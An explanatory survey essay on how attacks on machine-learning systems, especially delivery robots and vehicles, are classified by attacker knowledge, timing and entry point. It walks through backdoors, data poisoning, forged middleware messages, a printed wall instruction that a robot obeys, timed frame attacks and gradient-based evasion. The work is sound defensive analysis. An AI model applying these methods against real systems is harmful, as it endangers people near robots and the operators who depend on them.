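# Classifying attacks on machine-learning systems by knowledge, timing and location, and what standard threat models leave out for robots and vehicles

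## Threat models, attack taxonomies and the parts of a robot

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field's first major work to 2004, when researchers got spam past a filter with a few careful changes that left the text readable. The field's targets now include image classifiers, language models and embodied systems (machines such as robots, drones and cars that sense and act in the physical world).

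Researchers describe attacks on machine-learning systems with threat models, which set out what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and with taxonomies, which sort attacks into kinds. Both were developed largely for software that takes in a file or a message and returns an answer. A robot also has lenses, motors, radios and several computers. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that the usual categories do not reliably show where an attacker first gets into such a machine.

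### Threat models

Biggio and Roli build a threat model from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal covers the kind of damage and whether it is aimed at a specific target. A thief may want one customer's parcel, while a vandal is happy to stop any robot. Knowledge of the target's internals ranges from complete (white-box) through partial (grey-box) to almost none (black-box). Capability covers which data the attacker can change, and within what limits. For example, an attacker who disguises malware has to keep it working as malware, and one who puts a sticker on a sign has to make the sticker work from several angles and in poor light.

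With those three things fixed, an attack becomes an optimisation problem. In notation close to Biggio and Roli's, the attacker starts from an input $x$ and looks for

$$\max_{x' \in \Phi(x)} A(x', \theta)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the set of changes within the attacker's power, $\theta$ is what the attacker knows about the system, and $A$ measures how well the altered input $x'$ serves the goal. The practical use is that a designer can simulate the attack before releasing the system. It also keeps claims honest, since "this robot resists attack" means very little until someone writes down $\Phi$, $\theta$ and $A$.

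A threat model for a real machine is less mathematical. Alshammari, Luo and Chen (2024), in *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems*, surveyed 40 commercial delivery robots used in hospitals, hotels and restaurants. They assume an attacker who is either someone in the building or a criminal working over the network, and who can buy or rent the same model of robot and take its software apart. The attacker's goals are to tamper with deliveries (by redirecting them, swapping their contents or blocking them), to crash the robot into people or other robots, and to steal information such as maps of the building.

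Nothing in that list refers to a machine-learning model, and some of the goals can be achieved without fooling one. Alshammari and colleagues found that one vendor's robot-side app did not detect changes to its own code, and that its backup settings could expose indoor maps, delivery schedules and customer details. Their early-stage analysis covered only that app and ran it on an emulator, not on a robot, so it is weak evidence of how common such flaws are.

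### What a taxonomy is for

An attack taxonomy sorts attacks along one or more stated dimensions. Most taxonomies use when the attack happens and what the attacker knows, and some newer ones add where in the system the attack first takes effect.

The oldest reason for having a taxonomy is comparison. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, complained that organisations were collecting plenty of information about security incidents but could not combine it because each used its own terms. Adversarial machine learning has the same problem on a larger scale. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report more than 11,354 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024, and offer their taxonomy as a common language for it.

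Classifying attacks also shows which parts of a system have received little study. Liu and colleagues grouped 58 records of attacks on robots and similar agents by the parts of the system involved. Cameras and other sensors came up in 29 of them, while the robot's memory and the documents it retrieves came up in 2. In *SoK*, a review of 96 papers, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly found that research on the model and on the robot itself has grown faster than research on the cloud services, networks and suppliers that support it. Neither result measures how dangerous an attack is, and Liu and colleagues warn that a heavily studied kind of attack is not necessarily more likely in practice.

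Engineers with limited budgets also need attack categories that make clear which defences work against which attacks. Screening the training data, for example, does not protect against a sticker that someone later puts on a sign.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of damage

The basic vocabulary has four terms:

- **Evasion** changes an input to a deployed model so that it gives a wrong output. A spammer who misspells the words that a filter looks for is practising evasion.
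- **Poisoning** corrupts the training data, the training code or the model's parameters before deployment. Someone might label training photographs of bollards as clear pavement, and a robot that learned from them would drive at bollards.
- A **backdoor** is behaviour that an attacker plants before deployment and that appears only when a trigger is present. In a standard example, an image classifier works normally until a small white square appears in the picture, and then gives the label that the attacker chose.
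- A **privacy attack** extracts information that the system should have kept to itself. An attacker might question a model until its answers reveal whether one person's medical record was in the training data.

Security engineers also classify attacks by the property they violate. An attack on integrity makes the system produce wrong results that suit the attacker. An attack on availability prevents people from using the system when they need it. Vassilev and colleagues include in this category inputs designed to make a model use far more time and energy than usual. An attack on confidentiality exposes restricted information. Machine-learning papers tend to call this property "privacy", and Vassilev and colleagues explain that the term covers the theft of a model's weights as well as leaks of personal data.

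Physical injury is not a separate category among these three properties. Liu and colleagues add physical safety to the list of what an attacker may target. They also distinguish security, which concerns deliberate attacks, from safety, which also covers honest mistakes. A robot that fails to detect a bollard because of glare has a safety problem. If someone caused the failure deliberately, the robot also has a security problem, even though the damage is the same.

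### A delivery robot from sensor to motor

*A Unified AI, Embedded, Simulation, and Mechanical Design Approach* (Gamar, Abduljalil and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype sidewalk delivery robot from Mansoura University in Egypt. The robot weighs 15 kg, carries parcels of up to 5 kg and moves at up to 3 metres per second. Although it is a student-scale machine, it has most of the parts that matter for a threat model.

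*Sensing* comes first. A LiDAR measures distances with reflected laser light, a depth camera records colour images with a distance for each point, an inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, GPS gives a rough position outdoors, and encoders count wheel turns.

*State estimation* combines these readings into one estimate of where the robot is and what surrounds it. One program builds a map from the LiDAR scans while tracking the robot's position on it. Another, a Kalman filter, combines the inertial, GPS and wheel readings, giving more weight to the less noisy ones. A neural network finds cars, cyclists and pedestrians in the camera images, and a second network classifies traffic signs.

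*Planning* is split between a global planner, which chooses the route, and a faster local planner, which steers around obstacles that appear along it. The resulting *action* is a command for speed and steering.

All of this runs on a small general-purpose computer as a set of separate programs. The *middleware*, ROS 2, carries messages between them. One program publishes a message to a named channel, called a topic, and any program subscribed to that topic receives it.

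*Low-level control* runs on a second, simpler chip. The main computer sends it speed commands over a serial cable, and the chip repeatedly compares the commanded speed with the measured speed and adjusts motor power. (Control engineers call the physical process being controlled the "plant", which here is the motors, wheels and ground.) Gamar and colleagues describe the cable as one-way in one passage and as carrying sensor data back in another. A security analyst would need to find out which is correct, because an attacker could exploit each direction separately.

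If no valid command arrives for 200 milliseconds, the chip cuts the motors. As described, this timer protects against missing commands, but would accept a false command in the right format. It also illustrates why availability is difficult for robots, since stopping is the safe response to a fault but may be all that a vandal wants. Robots also need purely mechanical protection. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, treats interlocks and soft, yielding contact as necessary even when there are safeguards on the AI's behaviour.

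The last parts are the *cloud and update services*. The robot uploads its position, battery level and camera snapshots. Staff can trigger an emergency stop from a web page, and the command that unlocks the parcel compartment goes through the cloud too. The project also fine-tunes the robot's models on the uploaded data, so this data can affect how later versions behave.

Liu and colleagues write the whole sequence as a chain of symbols, one for each stage. At time $t$ the robot has a task $u$, stored context $m_t$ and sensor observations $o_t$. From these it forms an estimated state $s_t$, internal reasoning $h_t$, a plan $p_t$ and an action $a_t$. The action changes the robot's own condition, $r_{t+1}$, and then the state of the world, $x_{t+1}$, which determines the next observation, $o_{t+1}$. Because this is a closed loop, a small steering error at one moment gives the camera a slightly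 wrong view at the next. Several links in the chain are also trust boundaries, where information passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one.

The prototype has no language model. Many newer robots use one to plan, and some have a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single network that turns images and instructions directly into actions and may have no explicit counterpart to $s_t$, $h_t$ or $p_t$. We therefore give the delivery robot one upgrade, a planner that understands both images and text and can handle a request like "leave it with the porter".

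### Six attacks on the same robot

1. **A sticker on a sign** makes the robot's sign classifier report a different sign.
2. **Poisoned fine-tuning data**, slipped in among the snapshots in the cloud, teaches the next version of the model a wrong or hidden behaviour.
3. **A printed instruction** on a wall asks for all parcels to be left beneath it, and the robot reads the words correctly and complies.
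4. **A false LiDAR return**, produced by someone else's light source, puts an obstacle on the map where the pavement is clear.
5. **A forged middleware message** orders a right turn that the planner never asked for.
6. **A flipped bit in the stored model weights** changes one of the numbers from which the network computes its answers.

Several of these have precedents. Vassilev and colleagues list stop signs that models mistook for speed-limit signs among the field's well-known cases. *Risk Analysis and Policy Enforcement of Function Interactions in Robot Apps* (2021) reports an experiment with forged messages on a TurtleBot3, a small research robot. A malicious program shared a velocity topic with the robot's legitimate navigation software and repeatedly published "turn right" while the robot was driving down a corridor, causing it to crash. Gong and colleagues review attacks that poison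 the demonstrations used to fine-tune VLAs, and others that plant misleading signs in a scene. They note that many attacks that plant backdoors in models need white-box access and control of the training process, and that a misleading sign works only if it is visible, well placed and seen from a suitable angle.

Any of the six attacks could leave the robot stuck in the road or on the pavement, so sorting them by outcome would put them all in one category. Howard and Longstaff reviewed older schemes that grouped attacks by result and thought they gave little insight.

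### Four tests

Howard and Longstaff wanted the categories of a taxonomy to be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. Later lists reuse these ideas and add a few. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) applies five criteria from Nickerson and colleagues (2013): concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. Four tests drawn from such lists matter most for robots and vehicles.

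Two people who classify the same attacks independently should put them in the same categories. Howard and Longstaff call this repeatability, and *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) lists it as reliability. If a taxonomy fails this test, the number of attacks in each category depends partly on who classified them.

**Every relevant attack has a place in the taxonomy.** An "other" category doesn't meet this requirement, and Howard and Longstaff criticised an earlier taxonomy of security flaws for having several. Which attacks are relevant depends on the machine. For the delivery robot, a relevant attack is anything an attacker can do that changes how the robot behaves, stops it working or exposes information it holds.

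A useful taxonomy separates attacks that need different defences. A sticker on a sign and a printed instruction are both printed matter in front of a robot's camera, but they need different remedies. The sticker makes the robot misperceive the sign, so the remedy is better perception. The robot perceives the printed instruction correctly, but Liu and colleagues argue that it lacks a rule about whose words count as orders, which a better camera would not supply.

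**Categories survive changes of architecture.** *Towards an Improved Taxonomy of Attacks related to Digital Identities* (2024) includes a related criterion, that there should be a clear process for adding new items. Adding categories is easier than ensuring that existing ones keep their meaning when engineers rebuild the robot. For example, "attacks on the planner" is a clear category for the Mansoura prototype, but it becomes much less clear when planning happens inside a single VLA.

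The four tests do not include mutual exclusivity because real attacks tend to combine methods, as Howard and Longstaff saw in reports of internet break-ins. Liu and colleagues handle this by recording one primary entry point for each attack and separately listing the components it later affects. The tests also conflict. Finer categories better separate attacks that need different defences, but they create more borderline cases for two coders to disagree about. Howard and Longstaff expected even a satisfactory taxonomy to fall short somewhere because it only approximates what it classifies.

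## Classifying attacks by when they happen

The timing of an attack can mean the stage of the system's life at which the attacker acts, the order in which attacker and defender make their moves, or the moment within a single run, such as one trip by a delivery robot. Standard taxonomies classify timing only by stage, usually as "during training" or "after deployment".

### Causative and exploratory attacks

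*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) extends a preliminary version from 2006 and sorts attacks along three axes. The influence axis separates causative attacks, which use some control over the training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit a trained system's mistakes without affecting its training. The security-violation axis separates integrity attacks, which get harmful material through, from availability attacks, which make the system block legitimate material. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks on a particular item to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class. Two options on each axis give eight classes, although Barreno and colleagues regard the axes, especially specificity, as spectrums.

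Their examples concern a spam filter that learns from the words in emails. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that uses single words and ignores their order treats the two messages alike, so learning to accept the first makes it accept the pitch too. In a causative availability attack, the attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking normal mail.

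Exploratory attacks do not change the filter. In an integrity attack, a spammer replaces giveaway words with less common synonyms. In an availability attack, the spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a huge campaign, and the bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. This attack barely involves the learned part of the filter. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on learning components, and suspected that anyone who only wants to stop a service has easier ways to do it. A person can stop a delivery robot, for example, by standing in front of it.

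Causative attacks can work with very little data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, a widely known spam filter, useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. There is also a theoretical result from 1993, which Barreno and colleagues discuss. Kearns and Li showed that an attacker with full control over a fraction $\beta$ of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from getting its error rate down to $\varepsilon$ if

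$$\beta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For a target error rate of 1%, that is just under 1% of the examples. The result applies to one formal model of learning, which not every real system fits.

### From influence to stages

Later work turned the influence axis into a classification by timing. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* describes causative attacks as manipulating training data and exploratory attacks as exploiting the classifier. By 2025, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classified attacks by whether they occur in the training or deployment stage.

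Poisoning attacks happen during training, evasion and privacy attacks happen during deployment, and availability attacks can start in either stage. For generative models, which produce text, images and other content, Vassilev and colleagues divide training into pre-training on very large datasets, often scraped from the internet, and fine-tuning for a narrower use. Different organisations often do the two steps, so a robot maker that fine-tunes another company's model may inherit the effects of poisoned data it has never seen.

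The newer labels cover more attacks than the old ones. A supplier can hide malicious code in a model without controlling the training data, so the attack doesn't meet the definition of "causative", even though it happens before deployment.

"Causative" also describes what the attacker controls, while "training-time" describes when the attacker acts. The distinction makes no difference for a model that engineers train once and never change, but it matters for the spam filter in the examples, which retrains periodically on the mail it receives. The watch seller's harmless messages arrive while the filter is in daily use, and the attack works only if the filter retrains on them before the real campaign starts.

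### Attacks that span both stages

Backdoors are the best-known difficulty with classifying attacks by timing. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs to the finished model, but class them as poisoning, which puts them in the training stage. This is reasonable if the aim is to protect the training pipeline, but it leaves out the later stage, when the attacker manipulates what the finished model receives as input on the street.

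If the trigger is something the robot will pass anyway, such as a red postbox, the attacker doesn't have to present it and has nothing left to do after training.

Some newer backdoors also act gradually while the model is running. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SilentDrift, a backdoor attack on VLAs that output a short sequence of actions at a time. It hides a smooth deviation inside such a sequence. The survey also covers tiny perturbations and brief pauses that are individually harmless but add up to a failure. A defender cannot tell from the label "training-time" alone that the evidence is spread over many steps.

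Model updates make it harder to classify attacks by timing because a deployed robot can be collecting training data for its successor. Someone who stages misleading scenes in front of the Mansoura prototype, whose snapshots feed its fine-tuning, attacks both the current version's inputs and the next version's training data. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model and send their changes to a central server, so a whole fleet can be in service and in training at once. In continual learning, a model keeps adjusting its parameters as it works, so there is no boundary between training and deployment.

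Persistent memory produces a similar delay without any training. Suppose the upgraded delivery robot keeps notes between trips, and a false message leads it to record that parcels for number 12 go in the bin store. Its parameters have not changed, but on every later trip to number 12 the note is part of the stored context, which Liu and colleagues write as $m_t$. The attacker acted once, after deployment, but the result looks much like poisoning.

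A flipped bit in the stored weights is hard to classify for the opposite reason. It changes the model's parameters, as some poisoning does, but it can happen long after training.

Recording the attacker's action and its effect separately clears up most of this:

| Attack | When the attacker acts | What changes | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a sign | While the robot is in service | One stretch of camera images | At once |
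| Poisoned snapshots | While the current version is in service | The next version's parameters | After the update |
| Backdoor | Before deployment, and usually again to show the trigger | Parameters, then an input | When the trigger is in view |
| False note in memory | While the robot is in service | Stored context | On later tasks |
| Flipped bit in the weights | Possibly long after training | Parameters of the running model | When the network next uses the altered number |

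The gap between the second and fourth columns is the time a defender has to intervene. A team that retrains monthly might have weeks to find a poisoned snapshot. It has almost no time to respond to a sticker, so the protection has to be in place beforehand.

### Who moves last

Barreno and colleagues also describe attacks as games, and here timing means the order of moves. The defender goes first and chooses a learning procedure $H$. The attacker then chooses a procedure $A_E$ for generating the inputs that the finished system will face and, in a causative attack, a second procedure $A_T$ that shapes the training data. The causative game then plays out as

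$$X \sim A_T, \qquad f = H(X), \qquad E \sim A_E(X, f),$$

where $X$ is the training data, $f$ is the trained model and $E$ is the set of inputs on which it runs. In the exploratory game, $X$ comes from a fixed source that the attacker cannot influence. The important feature is that $A_E$ can depend on $f$. The defender commits to a method without having seen the attack, while the attacker may be able to study the result, for instance by sending it test inputs and watching what comes back.

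Evaluators can easily reverse this order by accident when testing a defence. An operator might train the delivery robot's sign classifier on last year's stickers and then report that those stickers no longer work. That test gives the defender the last move, but in practice a vandal can print a new sticker after the update. Both stickers are deployment-time attacks, so classifying them by life-cycle stage doesn't distinguish them. Vassilev and colleagues address the difference under attacker knowledge. Their definition of a white-box attack includes adaptive attacks, which take the system's defences into account.

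Barreno and colleagues also briefly consider an iterated version, in which the game repeats and each side has seen all the earlier rounds. A robot that receives regular updates is in a similar situation.

### Choosing the moment within a run

The timing of an attack can matter a great deal for an agent that acts in a closed loop, but it makes little difference for an image classifier, which handles each picture separately. Earlier attacks on game-playing agents that learn from rewards altered every frame the agent saw. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) asked how much damage an attacker could do by altering far fewer frames, which should also be harder to detect.

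For a game of $L$ steps, let $\delta_t$ be the alteration at step $t$, and let $b_t$ be 1 if the attacker uses it and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants to minimise the agent's total reward while keeping the number of attacks within a budget:

$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\; R(s_1 + b_1\delta_1, \ldots, s_L + b_L\delta_L) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma.$$

There are $2^L$ possible schedules, so solving this exactly is hopeless for a game of any length. Lin and colleagues used a shortcut. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives each available action a probability, and the attacker looks at the gap between the most and least preferred actions:

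$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(s_t, a) - \min_a \pi(s_t, a).$$

The attack alters the image only when $c(s_t)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$, so that the agent takes the action it had preferred least. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent has little preference between actions while the ball is far away, but strongly prefers one direction when the ball is about to reach its paddle. In the paper's illustration, an alteration at step 25 had no effect on the reward, and one at step 84 made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball.

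They tested the rule on five Atari games (Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Chopper Command) with agents trained by two algorithms, A3C and DQN. On average, attacking 25% of the time steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them. A second tactic, which used a planned series of alterations to lure the agent into a chosen state within 40 steps, worked more than 70% of the time in three of the games. It worked less often in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the future harder to predict.

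The threshold rule treats a strong preference for one action as a sign that a lot is at stake. This assumption is more suitable for Pong than for a robot on a street. A delivery robot on an empty pavement might give "straight on" a probability of 95%, so the gap would be large even though a brief error would do no harm. Critical states can be hard to find even in games. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in Breakout, three attacks that depend on finding such states did less damage than FGSM, a basic method of computing alterations that does not look for critical states.

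Work on robots has mostly replaced the fixed rule with a learned one. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked two policies that control a robot arm from camera images. They trained a separate network to calculate from each frame the direction and size of the push needed on the arm's next movement. The larger the push, the more often the attack alters frames. In one simulated scenario, it altered one frame in every 3.05 on average and succeeded every time, as did altering every frame. Fixed schedules that altered every second or every third frame succeeded less often.

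That result comes from one scenario, and the attack network struggled with tasks it had not seen in training. Huang and colleagues also ran a trial with a real arm holding a knife. The arm turned towards a nearby person and approached them in 4 of 10 attempts. For that trial they altered every frame of recorded sequences and replayed the altered sequences, so the trial is not evidence about timing.

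In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) apply the Atari attack's on-off choice and budget to simulated driving, but train an attacker to decide when to strike. The attacker begins by imitating earlier successful attacks because a tight budget leaves it few chances to learn by trial and error.

In *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026), the attacker chooses when to attack and which data stream to replace with old data. At a chosen step, the driving policy receives either a camera image or a set of vehicle readings from several steps earlier, while the other stream stays current. In the CARLA driving simulator, this attack caused collisions at more than twice the rate of the strongest competing attack, with 17.8% fewer attempts.

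The method exposes a weakness in how machines combine sensor readings. Synchronisation software typically pairs two messages if their reported timestamps differ by no more than a tolerance $\tau$, but it doesn't check when the sensors took the readings. A threat model that limits the attacker to small changes in each image would not cover this attack, because every reading is genuine and only the image's age has changed.

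These studies differ on which moments are critical. Huang and colleagues concentrate on the start of a movement, when a push sets its direction. For VLAs, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) instead gives later steps exponentially more weight, on the grounds that the end of a task needs precise control.

*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) trained an attacker to jam the signals of a conventional controller. On two standard balancing tasks, the attacker started jamming on the first tick, and in the matched comparison it needed no less jamming than an attacker who always starts immediately. On a simulated drone, it also started at or near the beginning, but it needed 31 ticks of jamming while the immediate attacker needed more than 80. The saving came from the pattern of jamming over several steps, not from waiting for a better moment to start.

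An attacker can also prepare most of an attack in advance. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) describes a set of prepared image patches, each of which makes a robot's policy behave in a particular way. Whenever the policy replans, the attacker picks a patch or leaves the image alone, and so can correct the robot's course as it drifts. The online attack in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) instead calculates a new alteration at every step from the current image and the model's weights, which requires much more computation while the robot is moving.

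### The delivery robot at a crossing

Suppose the delivery robot makes a 20-minute trip with a camera running at 10 frames a second, and crosses one 7-metre-wide road at 1 metre per second. The trip contains 12,000 frames, and the crossing takes up 70 of them. An attacker could therefore corrupt every frame of the crossing while altering fewer than 1% of the frames in the trip. A robot with 99% accuracy over whole trips could also be wrong on every frame while it is in the road.

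Fan and colleagues say that the best moment to attack a car at a junction is often while it is crossing, when traffic changes most. For the delivery robot, another reason to attack at a crossing is that errors are harder to undo there. On an empty pavement, half a second of bad steering at this speed moves the robot by at most 50 centimetres, and it can correct itself with the next good image. At the kerb, wrongly seeing the road as clear for half a second may be enough to send it out in front of a car.

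A false obstacle on the pavement only delays the robot, but one in the middle of the road also makes it stop where stopping is dangerous. The timer that cuts the motors when commands stop arriving would stop the robot in either place.

Some attacks on moving machines, such as slow sensor drift, do their damage gradually and have no decisive moment. The Atari attack assumes access to the agent's action preferences and control over individual frames, but an attacker who wants to strike at a particular moment may need much less. A sticker on the sign at the crossing comes into view only as the robot approaches, so the attacker sets the timing by choosing where to put it.

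## Classifying attacks by what the attacker knows

Someone who puts a misleading sticker beside a crossing may know nothing about the robots that pass it. The attack on Atari agents required knowing the probability that the agent gave to every action. Researchers usually describe this difference with the labels white-box, grey-box and black-box. These labels work fairly well for a single model on a computer but are less reliable for a robot, because researchers disagree about what counts as knowledge and whether the target is the model or the whole machine.

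### Knowledge as a list of four items

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of features (the measurements that the model takes as input), $f$ is the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, and $w$ is the set of parameters that training produces. A hat marks an item that the attacker has had to guess or rebuild, so $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ is a substitute training set.

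Take the delivery robot's sign classifier, and an attacker who wants to make it misread a stop sign. The classifier gives each possible sign $l$ a score $f_l(x)$ and picks the highest. If the true sign is $k$, the attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \Omega(x') = \max_{l \neq k} f_l(x') - f_k(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le d_{\max}, \;\; x_{\mathrm{lb}} \le x' \le x_{\mathrm{ub}}.$$

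$\Omega$ is the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer minus the score of the right one, and the attack succeeds when $\Omega$ is above zero. The first constraint limits the total change to the image. The second sets a permitted range for each pixel, and setting both ends of the range to the pixel's original value keeps that pixel unchanged. A researcher can use this to model a sticker, which changes part of the sign and none of the background. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer instead maximises that answer's score minus the highest score among the other answers.

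Only an attacker with the true $f$ and $w$ can compute $\Omega$ exactly. Everyone else maximises an estimate and hopes that the real classifier behaves similarly. Biggio and Roli distinguish four situations, which look like this for the sign classifier:

| Setting | Knowledge | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$ | The robot's own network and the photographs that trained it |
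| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (grey-box) | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$ | The network's design and input format, plus the attacker's own photographs of signs |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (grey-box) | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$ | The input format and some photographs, with a guess at the kind of model |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$ | A general idea of what the classifier does, and perhaps its answers to test images |

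Biggio and Roli point out that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows something about the target. The attacker knows what the classifier is for, and so has a rough idea of its training data. They also need some idea of which changes could affect the output. For example, adding code that never runs will not help malware evade a detector that monitors programs as they run, so an attacker has to know or discover that the detector works this way. This is easier with an image classifier, because attackers already know that the inputs are pixels.

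### Gradients, surrogates and queries

A much simpler classifier shows how the attacker uses each level of knowledge. Suppose it looks only at the brightness of three patches of the stop sign, and that

$$\Omega(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. For the clean sign $\Omega = -0.6$, so the classifier is right. The attacker can change each patch by at most 0.2.

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each input. In this example, the gradient is $(2, -1, 0.5)$. The best attack is to brighten the first and third patches and darken the second, which adds $0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7$ to $\Omega$. This raises $\Omega$ to 0.1, and the classifier misreads the sign. FGSM, the basic method mentioned earlier, takes one such step on a neural network. Because a network's gradient changes with the input, a stronger method called projected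 gradient descent takes many small steps and returns the image to within the permitted limits after each one.

A grey-box attacker trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the real classifier, and computes the surrogate's gradient. Suppose this gradient has the right sign for the first two patches and the wrong sign for the third. The attacker then darkens the third patch instead of brightening it. On the real classifier, the three changes raise $\Omega$ by $0.4 + 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.5$, to $-0.1$, and the attack fails. If $\Omega$ had started at $-0.4$ for the clean sign, the same attack would have worked despite the mistake. An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was designed on.

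Attacks developed on a surrogate model often transfer to the target. Vassilev and colleagues report evidence that different models learn intersecting decision boundaries, so a change that crosses one boundary often crosses another. They also cite Demontis and colleagues, who found that transfer depends mainly on how inherently vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. Researchers have used a surrogate to evade Proofpoint's commercial email protection.

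A black-box attacker who can see the scores doesn't need a surrogate. They can brighten one patch slightly, by $h$, and measure the effect:

$$\frac{\partial \Omega}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\Omega(x + h e_i) - \Omega(x)}{h},$$

where $e_i$ stands for a change to patch $i$ alone. Three patches take four queries, including one for the clean sign. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers and would take 3,073 queries for a single gradient. Researchers have therefore worked hard on cheaper methods, and Vassilev and colleagues say that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries in total. Some attacks work even if the attacker sees only the final answer. They start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move along the boundary towards the original.

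These query counts are practical for an online service that answers in milliseconds. On a street, one query could mean putting up an altered sign and waiting to see what the robot does. At a minute per attempt, 1,000 queries would take nearly 17 hours, and the robot's behaviour might not reveal how it classified the sign. An attacker who buys or rents the same robot, as Alshammari and colleagues assume, can run the queries at home. They may also obtain the weights by reverse-engineering the software, after which they would no longer need queries.

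### Why researchers test defences against attackers who know them

In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack succeeded with only 0.025% of the samples. They thought the detector's complicated nonlinear transformation made it hard to evade. Biggio and Roli attribute the result to the attack, which suited linear classifiers but was too simple for a nonlinear one. Biggio, Roli and their co-authors then evaded the nonlinear classifier by following its gradient directly. Šrndić and Laskov later used that method to show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

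Some defences for neural networks make the gradient useless to an attacker without correcting the errors that the gradient would have revealed. An attacker can get round this by using a smoother surrogate model or by approximating the part of the network that blocks the gradient. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that bypassed 10 methods for detecting altered images and another that defeated 13 published defences with attacks designed for each. They therefore recommend testing new defences against both well-known and adaptive attacks.

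Biggio and Roli added a defence to the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that recognises 28 kinds of object. The defence rejects an image if the network's internal description of it is far from anything in the training data. This helped against small changes, but larger ones gave an image of a laundry detergent the internal description of a different object, although it still looked nothing like that object to a person. Biggio and Roli measured accuracy over a range of attack strengths, and a test at one low strength would have made the defence look much better than it was.

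White-box tests estimate the worst case, so they are useful even if, as practitioners object, few real attackers compute gradients. Biggio and Roli describe the result as an empirical upper bound on the damage, but a weak attack can make that bound too low. The PDF detector, for example, looked safe until someone tried a better attack.

Secrecy can still slow an attacker down, but it is risky to rely on. Once a former employee leaks a secret or someone learns it by taking a robot apart, the robot maker cannot make it secret again, and the fleet may stay in service for years afterwards.

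### A finer description of grey-box attackers

"Grey-box" covers everyone from an attacker who lacks only the training data to one who has little more than the name of the algorithm. "Black-box" has also varied. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, found that the black-box attacker in one paper knew all the features the model used, while the one in another paper had only the raw data. They propose describing attackers along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

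- **Features:** which of the model's inputs the attacker knows about.
- **Algorithm:** which learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the attack, and how closely it matches the real one.
- **Instances:** which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

Their example is a commercial malware detector with a public architecture and private training data. Some of its features are known, such as the system calls a program makes, and others are secret, such as the program's reputation score. "Grey-box" correctly describes anyone attacking it, but a designer can't tell from that label which of these secrets matters.

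Each limitation that FAIL describes causes a different problem for the attacker. Without the right features or algorithm, the attacker's surrogate approximates the real model poorly. Without the right training examples, the attack may exploit a gap in the surrogate's data that the real model's data doesn't have. If the attacker has little leverage, the features they cannot change may cancel out the effect of those they can. Suppose the delivery robot checked every sign it saw against a map of expected signs. A sticker would change the camera image but not the map, so even an attacker who knew every weight in the classifier might fail.

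Leverage is a capability, so Biggio and Roli would include it in the set of permitted changes, $\Phi$, rather than in $\theta$. Listing it beside the three kinds of knowledge is useful because the features an attacker knows often differ from those they can change. An attacker can even change a feature by accident. Suciu and colleagues mention one who posts tweets to influence a model that uses particular words as features, which also changes the number of tweets, another feature the model may use.

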